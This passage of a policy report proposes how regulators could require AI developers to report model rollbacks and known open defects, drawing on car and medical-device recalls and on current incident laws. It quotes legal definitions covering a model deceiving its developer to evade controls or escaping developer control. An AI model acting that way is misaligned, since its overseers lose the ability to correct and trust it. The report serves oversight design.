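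This complicates the earlier inequality, which assumed that the developer already knew about the defect. A penalty for leaving known defects in place encourages developers to act on them, but it can also discourage developers from looking for defects. If the penalty lowers d more than it raises the chance of reversal after detection (r), more defects will stay in place. An overseer who wants to penalise delay therefore also has to check how well the developer monitors its models.

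A slow recall is not enough to show that managers were reluctant, because some delays have less to do with incentives. A study of 528 American toy recalls by 216 firms between 1993 and 2008, summarised in strategy+business, found that the time from a product's first sale to its recall depended on whether the firm's approach was preventive or reactive, whether the defect was in the design or the manufacturing, and where the firm was in the supply chain.

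### General Motors' ignition switches

GM's delay in recalling the Chevrolet Cobalt and similar small cars shows that a company can know about a fault for years without counting it as a defect. The ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the power steering, power brakes and airbags. GM originally said it knew of 13 deaths (Fortune, 2015). GM's compensation fund eventually linked the switch to 124 deaths and 275 injuries and paid out $594.5 million (CNNMoney, 2015).

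Most of the history is in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (Valukas, 2014), the Senate testimony of the lawyer who investigated the delay for GM, and in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges* (2015).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| By 2002 | An engineer approves a switch that turns more easily than GM's own specification allows |
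| 2004–2005 | Drivers report stalls; GM decides that safety is not at stake and rejects a better key that would cost less than a dollar a car |
| 2006 | The same engineer approves a stiffer switch but keeps the old part number |
| 2007 | A Wisconsin state trooper links the switch to airbags that failed in a fatal crash; GM sends the report to NHTSA |
| 2011 | GM's outside lawyers warn that it could have to pay punitive damages |
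| Spring 2012 | GM staff know that the switch can disable airbags |
| 2013 | An expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer takes switches apart and discovers the 2006 change |
| February–March 2014 | GM recalls 2.19 million cars in three steps |

For most of this period GM did not understand the fault. According to Valukas, the engineers who examined the stalls in 2004 and 2005 did not realise that the airbags would fail when the key turned. Investigators then struggled for years to explain why cars from the 2008 model year onwards had very different accident data, because the unchanged part number implied that the switch was identical.

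A car maker must notify NHTSA within five working days of determining that a defect affects safety. GM knew enough to act in spring 2012, but it ignored this duty and took about 20 months to notify the agency. The rule is weak because the five days start only when the company makes its own determination. Some GM staff kept the investigation "offline", outside the normal recall process, until the company could fully explain the problem.

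In NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), GM admitted missing the deadline and agreed not to wait until it had found the exact cause or a remedy before deciding on a recall. For a year, it also had to give NHTSA a monthly list of every safety issue it was considering in cars already on the road. A similar list from an AI developer would help an overseer estimate r, because it would include known defects that the developer had not reversed.

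A 2000 law also requires car makers to send NHTSA quarterly early warning reports, including all claims of death and injury. *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015), by the U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, found that GM sent about 2,000 death and injury reports on the affected cars between 2003 and 2013. But GM miscategorized some reports. It filed one employee's account of a knee knocking the key under "Engine and Engine Cooling" and a similar account under "Electrical". It filed the crash in the trooper's report as involving none of the listed components. NHTSA made miscategorization easier by having only 24 codes for cars with more than 15,000 components.

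NHTSA had the power to inspect GM's records but had never used it on any manufacturer's early warning data. The head of its defects office said it relied on the "honor system". Two NHTSA employees reviewed the trooper's report in 2007 without noting the link to the switch. By 2014, one employee was screening about 330 consumer complaints a day and setting aside roughly 90% of them. An overseer who collects detailed reports from AI developers could fail in the same way without enough trained staff to read them.

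The penalty for missing the deadline was $35 million, the legal maximum, or about $16 for each recalled car. Without the cap, the statutory penalty of $7,000 per car would have totaled more than $15 billion. Prosecutors obtained another $900 million in 2015. Customers hardly punished the company, whose US sales rose 5.3% in 2014 (Michigan Public, 2015).

GM recalled more than 30 million vehicles in 2014. This was its worst year judged by recalls, but also the year it finally dealt with faults it had left in place for up to a decade. NHTSA encouraged this change by penalising late recalls rather than frequent ones. Its acting head told reporters that there was "no such thing as an automaker overreacting to a safety defect" (Friedman, 2014, *GM Consent Order Press Conference*). This is an exaggeration, because recalls are costly, but it made clear that the agency would not hold a prompt recall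 against a company.

### Grading recalls and recording who started them

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigns each recall of a medical product to one of three classes.

| Class | Likely effect of using the product |
|---|---|
| I | A reasonable probability of serious harm to health or death |
| II | Temporary or reversible harm, or a remote probability of serious harm |
| III | Harm to health is unlikely |

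The recall class describes how dangerous the product is, so a company that recalls a deadly device within a day gets the same class as one that waits a year. A similar grade for AI reversals would separate Anthropic's word limit in Claude Code, which slightly reduced the quality of the tool's work, from a fault that could contribute to a suicide. The grade would have to be open to revision, because the evidence that GPT-4o's flattery might do serious harm emerged in the months after the rollback.

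The FDA's records also show whether the firm or the agency initiated a recall. Researchers who study car recalls often use a stricter test than the company's own description. In *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* (2022), a recall is voluntary only if NHTSA had not opened an investigation before the manufacturer acted. Under this test, xAI's first limit on Grok's image editing would be voluntary, because Ofcom opened its formal investigation three days later. The broader restrictions that followed would not be. The test needs only two dates, but it misses informal pressure, such as Ofcom's earlier demand for an explanation.

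Firms also care about what an event is called. Representatives of the Canadian Food Inspection Agency told Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) that "recall" seemed to be the trade's least preferred term, and that avoiding it could make a danger seem less serious. An AI developer can similarly call an event a "rollback" or an "improvement", so the overseer should decide both the event's type and its grade.

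It is unclear whether grading makes firms act sooner, because the studies above compare recalls by size, order or timing, not by severity class. In theory, a low grade could make firms more willing to make small corrections, which a plain count is most likely to discourage. But a high grade could make them more reluctant to act on the most dangerous faults, where delay does the most harm.

Another FDA rule may matter more. According to Roddel, the agency's recall data for drugs and devices include the date the firm became aware of the defect, so the FDA can measure how long the firm took to act. NHTSA doesn't require this date, and the researchers think that requiring it would discourage car makers from waiting for each other. But the firm supplies the date itself, and GM's "offline" investigation suggests how a company could dispute when it became aware.

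### What carries over to hosted models

Some common reasons for a slow recall don't apply to a hosted model. Car makers need parts, and *Ford's Many Recalls Are Leading To Months-Long Waits For Dealer Repairs* (Kalmowitz, 2026) reports that Ford owners have waited months for repairs. A developer that has kept an earlier version of its model can restore it within about a day, without knowing what caused the fault. An overseer therefore has more reason to suspect reluctance when a developer leaves a serious defect in place for two weeks after discovering it than when a car maker does.

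A rollback also reaches every user at once, whereas some owners never take a recalled car to a dealer. Ford's audit shows that even a completed repair may not have worked. After a rollback, the developer can check on its own servers which version is running. Published weights are more like cars because users have their own copies, but the developer has no list of those users to contact.

The main finding about car recalls, from Kalaignanam and colleagues, is that companies improved after large ones. This is hard to apply to hosted models because the size of a rollback mostly reflects how many people use the product. A severe fault might be the equivalent of a large recall, since managers would also find it hard to dismiss, but nobody has tested this.

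The biggest disadvantage for outside investigators is that a rollback leaves them no faulty product to examine. The Cobalt investigation advanced because an expert could take apart switches from different years. When OpenAI removed the April 2025 update, outsiders were left with screenshots and could no longer test it against the version that replaced it. OpenAI had also used the name GPT-4o for several different models, much as GM used one part number for two switches. Unlike a switch, a saved copy of a model's weights doesn't wear out, but outsiders can use it only if the developer keeps it and gives them access.

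Car researchers could also compare recalls with injury data and owner surveys, which did not depend on a company's decision to recall. There is no comparable independent measure of harm from chatbots.

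## Writing the reporting rule

Developers have most of the information that outsiders lack about reversals, such as which tests they ran before a release and which defects they have left in place. A regulator could require them to report it. California and the European Union already require reports of some AI incidents, and New York soon will. Most of the events reconstructed above would have fallen outside their definitions, but a rule about reversals could use some of their deadlines and wording.

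### What current law covers

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws define a "critical safety incident" in almost the same words. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the Californian law, lists four kinds:

- someone gets at a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or injury results
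- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

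The European definition is wider. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, sets out one way to comply.

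| | California | New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Start of the clock | Developer discovers the incident | Developer determines that an incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe so | Developer becomes aware that its model was involved |
| Content | Date, why the event qualifies, short description, any link to internal use | Same as California | Also the harm, chain of events, response, root cause and related near misses |
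| Readers | State officials; the public gets anonymised yearly totals | Same as California | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) has the best wording of the three on when the reporting period begins, because a developer can't postpone the deadline by declining to reach a conclusion, as General Motors did with its ignition switches.

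California enacted SB 53 after most of the events below, so applying the definitions to them tests only the wording.

| Event | California and New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | No | Possibly, but months after the rollback |
| Gemini's images of people, 2024 | No | Probably not |
| Grok's antisemitic posts, July 2025 | No | Arguable |
| Grok's sexualised images, 2025–26 | No | Probably |

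The state laws would not cover GPT-4o even if its flattery contributed to several deaths, because the model did none of the things they list. The EU code does cover serious harm to mental health, but OpenAI's reporting period would have started only when it suspected a link between the model and a particular death or injury, perhaps when Adam Raine's parents sued in August 2025. Its report would then have been about the death and mentioned the rollback only as background.

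For Grok's antisemitic posts, the answer depends on whether they infringed EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, which lawyers could argue either way. The case is stronger for the sexualised images, because the code names child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images among the risks that providers should consider.

The EU code comes closer to covering reversals with its concept of a near miss, when a serious incident could have happened but didn't. After a near miss, a developer may have to update its Model Report, the safety file it gives the AI Office. The report must describe the versions in use and include the system prompt, so a rollback should eventually appear there. For its most capable models, a developer must update the report at least every six months, unless their abilities and tendencies are unchanged since the last one. A developer that released a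 faulty update and rolled it back between two reports could argue that nothing had changed.

The code also requires developers to do a new risk assessment before releasing a change that will materially alter a model's behaviour. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be fairly subtle, so it would probably have concluded that this duty didn't apply.

Separate European guidance doesn't fill the gap. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents covers high-risk AI systems but not general-purpose models. The Commission issued a reporting form for those models on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*, but the form follows the code's list of information and so has the same limits.

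Article 93 of the EU AI Act also lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate". The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and if the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case. Because the dialogue is optional, the EU procedure doesn't guarantee more notice than the 90 minutes Anthropic says US officials gave it before the Fable 5 order.

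Developers would still need to report reversals even if incidents were defined much more broadly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists a $25.6 million scam and the accidental deletion of a company's code among its examples of harm. A rollback might not have prevented the scam, since an older model might have been just as useful to the scammers. Google's pause of Gemini's image generation revealed a good deal about the company's testing, although nobody was injured.

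### Proposals in Congress

Several bills in the current US Congress would make developers report more, but they focus on dangerous abilities and security failures, not on rollbacks.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, keeps the state laws' four kinds of incident but drops the death or injury requirement for two of them. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that three of the four triggers now require no harm. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

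The wider definition would still miss the cases above. For example, it includes unauthorised changes to a model's weights, but xAI blamed Grok's posts about South Africa in May 2025 on an "unauthorized modification" to the system prompt. A rule about reversals therefore has to cover every layer of the product, including the system prompt.

Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would require frontier AI developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents within seven days. Moran says the bill is needed because the United States has no clear and formal way to learn when something goes wrong with frontier models (Office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran, *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*). The Commerce Department would set the reporting thresholds in consultation with developers and other experts (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier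 AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*), so the bill could cover serious reversals if the department chose to include them.

Moran and Representative Ted Lieu also proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, days after OpenAI disclosed a cyber incident involving two of its models. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced systems, and would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026)). The law would make reversals technically easier, but orders issued under it would belong in the separate record of government decisions.

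New York may not need a new law to require this reporting, because the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) lets the office that runs the RAISE Act consider additional reporting requirements that "facilitate safety and transparency". The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. A developer could object that the act is about catastrophic risk, not excessive flattery, so the requirement would be easier to defend if the office started with reversals connected to dangerous abilities.

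### The event record

Each reversal needs a record that lets the overseer judge the pre-release checks separately from the response after release. A record filled in for GPT-4o is still missing a lot of information, even with two company accounts and a newspaper investigation to draw on.

| Field | Entry for the GPT-4o update | Missing from the public accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Date and layer of the change | 24–25 April 2025; weights | How much the system prompt contributed |
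| Who found the defect | Users and OpenAI's monitoring; OpenAI was sure by 27 April | Which of them noticed first |
| Warnings before release | Some testers found the model slightly off; employees say the team discussed sycophancy | Any written objection, and who overruled it |
| Tests that existed | Offline evaluations, safety tests, hands-on testing and an A/B test; none for sycophancy | Most of the results |
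| Exposure time | 4 to 5 days from the end of the rollout, or 5 to 6 from its start; more than four months if the milder fault counts | Exact hours |
| Users affected | Unknown; ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users | How many people received sycophantic answers |
| Action taken | Prompt change on 27 April; rollback on 28–29 April | How much each step helped |
| Cause | Several training changes that together weakened the main reward signal | Whether later work confirmed this |
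| Recurrence | The restored version had a milder form of the fault | Separate scores for the two versions |

The entry for cause should note that OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment". The entry for warnings should include the company's statement that it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before the launch, because a missing test is harder to excuse when the developer was already aware of the risk.

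The state laws' incident reports have no fields for earlier warnings, existing tests, exposure time or recurrence. The EU code's list is much better because it includes start and end dates, the people harmed, the response and a root cause analysis. But it doesn't specifically cover whether anyone objected to the release or whether a relevant test existed, the two facts most useful for judging pre-release assurance.

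Developers can provide some of this quickly. Google explained the Gemini pause after one day, and OpenAI and xAI each published a detailed account about three days after acting. A short notice within 72 hours is therefore realistic, with the full record due after 30 days. The developer should have to correct the record when it learns more. SB 53 and the RAISE Act provide only that a developer "may" file an amended report, which would have let OpenAI say nothing more about the restored version.

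### Comparing four designs

The overseer also has to decide which figures to calculate from these records, and each choice gives developers a different way to look good.

| Design | Behaviour it invites | How the three main cases would look |
|---|---|---|
| Raw count with a threshold | Delaying reversals, above all the one that would cross the threshold | One reversal each |
| Count weighted by severity | Correcting small faults freely; disputing grades; hesitating over the worst faults | GPT-4o probably worst, but only once evidence of harm emerged |
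| Exposure time alone | Reversing quickly; monitoring less, because an undiscovered defect has no recorded time | Grok best at 16 hours; Gemini worst at 21 days |
| Reversals beside known serious defects left in place | Repairing or reversing known defects; avoiding calling them known or serious | One reversal each, plus the sycophancy that remained in GPT-4o |

A raw count is the easiest measure to check, but it can't distinguish the imaginary Developers A and B, who both expect 1.62 reversals a year. Weighting by severity would penalize developers less for small corrections but most for reversing the most dangerous defects. Ranking by exposure time would put Grok first, although xAI's checks were the weakest of the three.

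The paired report distinguishes the two developers. Both would list the same number of reversals, but Developer A would list an average of 0.18 known defects left in place and Developer B an average of 1.98. The actual counts would be whole numbers and would vary by chance, so the overseer would need several quarters to see the difference. The report would still omit defects that the developers had not detected.

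The list of open defects also gives earlier warning than reversals do. In the votes in NRC's *Results of the Revised Reactor Oversight Process Pilot Program* (2000), Chairman Richard Meserve asked for leading rather than lagging indicators. A reversal is a lagging indicator, since the defect has already reached users and the developer has already acted. The overseer can still act on an open defect before it does further harm.

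### Making a hidden defect cost more than a reversal

The earlier inequality shows what the paired report has to achieve. A developer that reverses an update loses c by giving up the update and k by having the reversal counted. If it leaves the defect in place, it bears sL, its share of the harm. Suppose that a developer loses m through scrutiny and bad publicity when it lists an open defect, and that hiding one carries a penalty F if the overseer finds out, which happens with probability q.

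Suppose a defect will do harm of 3, half of it to the developer, and that c = 2, k = 1, m = 2 and F = 10. Reversing is the right decision for society because the harm exceeds c.

| Developer's choice | Raw count, no penalty for hiding | Paired report, q = 1/4 | Paired report, q = 1/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 3.0 | **3.0** | 3.0 |
| Leave in place and list | Not required | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Leave in place and hide | **1.5** | 4.0 | **2.0** |

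The bold figure marks the developer's cheapest choice. With only a raw count, the developer leaves the defect alone. With the paired report and a one-in-four chance of discovery, reversing is cheapest and hiding is most expensive. If the chance falls to one in twenty, hiding is cheapest again and the duty to list defects has no effect. F would have to exceed 30 to change that.

Existing penalties are probably too low to make developers disclose defects. The RAISE Act fines developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If a violation had a one-in-twenty chance of discovery, the expected first fine would be at most $50,000. Moran's bill would work better. PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* summarises the bill's penalty as up to $2 million per violation, with each further day a separate offence.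 A developer that hid a reportable defect for 30 days could owe $60 million, so the pressure to disclose would grow with time.

### A draft rule and how to verify it

Four duties would be enough to produce the paired report:

1. Within 72 hours of starting a reversal, the developer notifies the overseer of the product, the layer and the kind of act. Minor corrections can wait for a quarterly return.
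2. Within 30 days, it files the full event record, which it corrects whenever new facts change an entry.
3. Every quarter, it lists the serious defects it knows of in released products. For each, it gives the date when it first had reason to suspect the defect, any mitigation, and its plan. It also reports how many updates it made.
4. For five years, it keeps a working copy of every version it reverses, including the prompt and filters, along with the related test results and messages.

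The quarterly return keeps the rule from discouraging small, easy corrections. The five-year retention period matches the EU code's for incident documents. The code warns that developers can lose or overwrite information about an incident before they recognise it as one, so they must start keeping records before anything goes wrong.

The overseer should publish the reversals under each developer's name, since users have usually noticed them already. California and New York will publish only anonymised totals of their incident reports, and with so few frontier developers, such totals would be nearly useless for comparing companies. The list of open defects needs more protection because attackers could use it to find flaws to exploit. Publishing the number of open defects and their ages would be enough.

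To check these reports, the overseer needs access to three sets of internal records: the deployment log, which shows when each version ran; the system in which staff record faults; and the minutes of launch decisions. It can check a random sample instead of reading everything. Suppose a developer has left 10% of the serious faults in its internal system off the quarterly list. An inspector who picks 30 serious faults at random from that system and compares them with the list has a 96% chance of finding at least one omission (1 − 0.9³⁰).

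Sampling can't find faults that staff never wrote down, such as those GM's staff investigated "offline". The overseer has to find these through whistleblowers and its own tests of the versions that the developer kept. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the Californian law because it provides no systematic way to verify compliance and so relies on press reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter asked the AI Office to open a dedicated whistleblower channel.

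They also supported expanding the Commission's AI safety unit to 100 people and assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have duties under that chapter. That would be roughly 7 to 20 staff per company, far better staffing than at NHTSA, where a single employee screened 330 complaints a day.

The FRONTIER Act would give part of this work to licensed private organisations that assess how the largest developers monitor and handle risks. Such an organisation could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. That would give it a reason to report bad news about a client. The bill also requires these organisations to be independent of the AI industry, which matters because they would get most of their work from the same few companies.

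### Responding to a reversal

When a developer reverses a release, the overseer should first examine the cause rather than impose a penalty. Stronger responses should depend on facts that reflect badly on the developer regardless of how many reversals it has made.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| One reversal with a complete event record | The overseer reviews the developer's analysis of the cause and normally closes the case |
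| Second fault that the same check should have caught | Inspectors examine that check, and the developer demonstrates that it now catches both faults |
| Launch despite a relevant warning | Inspectors interview the testers and review who has the power to stop a launch |
| Serious defect known for 14 days without a mitigation | A named executive explains the delay, and the overseer can set a deadline |
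| Deliberately false or missing entry | Fines, a search of earlier records, and no protection for later self-reports |

Under this scheme, Google's pause of Gemini's image generation would have led only to a review of the cause. Reviewers would have asked OpenAI about the testers it overruled, and focused more on its launch decisions than on its lack of a sycophancy test.

The scheme would have made the most difference at xAI. The company's faults of February and May 2025 both came from unreviewed changes to Grok's instructions, so the second would have triggered an inspection before July. Inspectors might have noticed that software updates could also add instructions. It's impossible to know whether they would have acted within eight weeks, but a count with a threshold of three or more would not have triggered an inspection in that time.

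A review of causes should also cover how the developer finds and corrects its own faults. NRC commissioner Nils Diaz called each plant's corrective action programme "the foundation of good safety performance" and complained that agency staff had not given it enough emphasis. If a developer finds a weak test after one reversal and looks for the same weakness elsewhere, the overseer may not need to add anything.

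The responses also need to be predictable. In the same votes, Commissioner Jeffrey Merrifield objected to a plan that let NRC staff depart from the agency's table of responses whenever they thought it appropriate. Diaz wanted a senior official to approve each departure in advance and the commissioners to receive a yearly summary. An AI overseer would need similar limits, because after the Fable 5 order a developer could reasonably fear that its treatment would depend on its relations with the government.

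### Protecting prompt self-reports

A developer will be more willing to report a defect if the report doesn't automatically expose it to a fine. The EU code moves in this direction by stating that a serious incident report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but this doesn't rule out the regulator punishing the reported conduct. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, compares the statement to European data protection law, under which a company that notifies the authorities of a data breach doesn't automatically face sanctions. The firm is unsure whether the principle will hold in practice.

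American aviation offers firmer protection. Pilots and others can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA. If the FAA later finds a violation, it waives the penalty as long as the person reported it within 10 days, the violation was inadvertent, no crime or accident was involved, and the person had no violation in the previous five years. A separate programme lets airlines avoid fines for violations they disclose before the FAA learns of them, if they stop the violation and fix its cause.

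The requirement to report before the regulator knows would suit open defects much better than prominent rollbacks, where users often notice the fault first. A developer is most tempted to say nothing when it finds mild sycophancy in its own data and no one has complained publicly, which is also when the overseer would learn the most from a report.

The main objection to protecting developers from fines for the faults they report is that this would also protect careless developers. A company could skip its tests, release whatever it liked, report each fault within 72 hours and never pay a fine. Its record would even look cooperative. The risk is serious because careless developers have more faults to report and would benefit most from an unconditional promise not to fine them.

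The protection should therefore cover only fines for the reported defect, and only the first fault of each kind. It should not apply if the developer overruled a relevant warning or had already left the defect unmitigated for 14 days. It also should not prevent lawsuits by people the model harmed, or inspections. On these terms, xAI could have had protection for Grok's February 2025 fault but not for the May and July faults. OpenAI would have lost protection for the GPT-4o update if the employees' account of the testers' warning is correct.

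This last condition could lead a company to discourage testers from writing down their doubts. If launch records contained no objections at all, inspectors would have reason to talk to the testers. A careless developer could also ship many faults of different kinds and claim protection for each. The overseer would then have to rely on the reversal rate per update, measured over enough updates to be meaningful.

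### How developers could evade the rule

Developers can follow the wording of a rule and still defeat its purpose. Most ways of doing this leave evidence that an overseer can find if they know where to look.

| Evasion | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Calling a rollback an update | The deployment log shows an earlier version returning, or the "new" version gives nearly the same answers as an old one |
| Mitigating silently | New prompt lines or filters follow a rise in complaints; outsiders who repeat fixed test questions see a sudden change |
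| Splitting releases | Updates become smaller and more frequent, while users encounter as many faults as before |
| Recording defects late or as minor | Staff messages or lawsuits reveal earlier or more serious warnings |
| Monitoring less | Users and researchers find a growing share of the defects |
| Keeping models internal for longer | The time between the end of training and public release grows |

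None of this evidence proves bad faith. Smaller updates are often safer, and a longer delay before release may mean better testing. Silent mitigation is probably the most likely evasion, because it takes little effort and a developer could sincerely regard a prompt change as routine maintenance. The quarterly list makes avoiding the word "rollback" less useful, because a developer that has mitigated a serious defect must keep it on the list until tests show that it is gone.

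Reduced monitoring is harder to deal with, because a developer can't list defects it hasn't found. The overseer could ask researchers to send it the defect reports they send the developer, then compare them with the quarterly lists. It could also require minimum monitoring after release, such as regularly checking sampled conversations for signs of distress, as OpenAI did after GPT-5's launch.

A rule about public releases can do least about developers who evade it by keeping models in internal use for longer. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues note in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic had Mythos Preview available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. California requires large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of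 catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and New York will do the same from January 2027. A regulator could require these summaries to include any internal model that staff switched off or restricted because of its behaviour, using the same event record but a separate count. It could then see whether a fall in public reversals coincided with more internal shutdowns.
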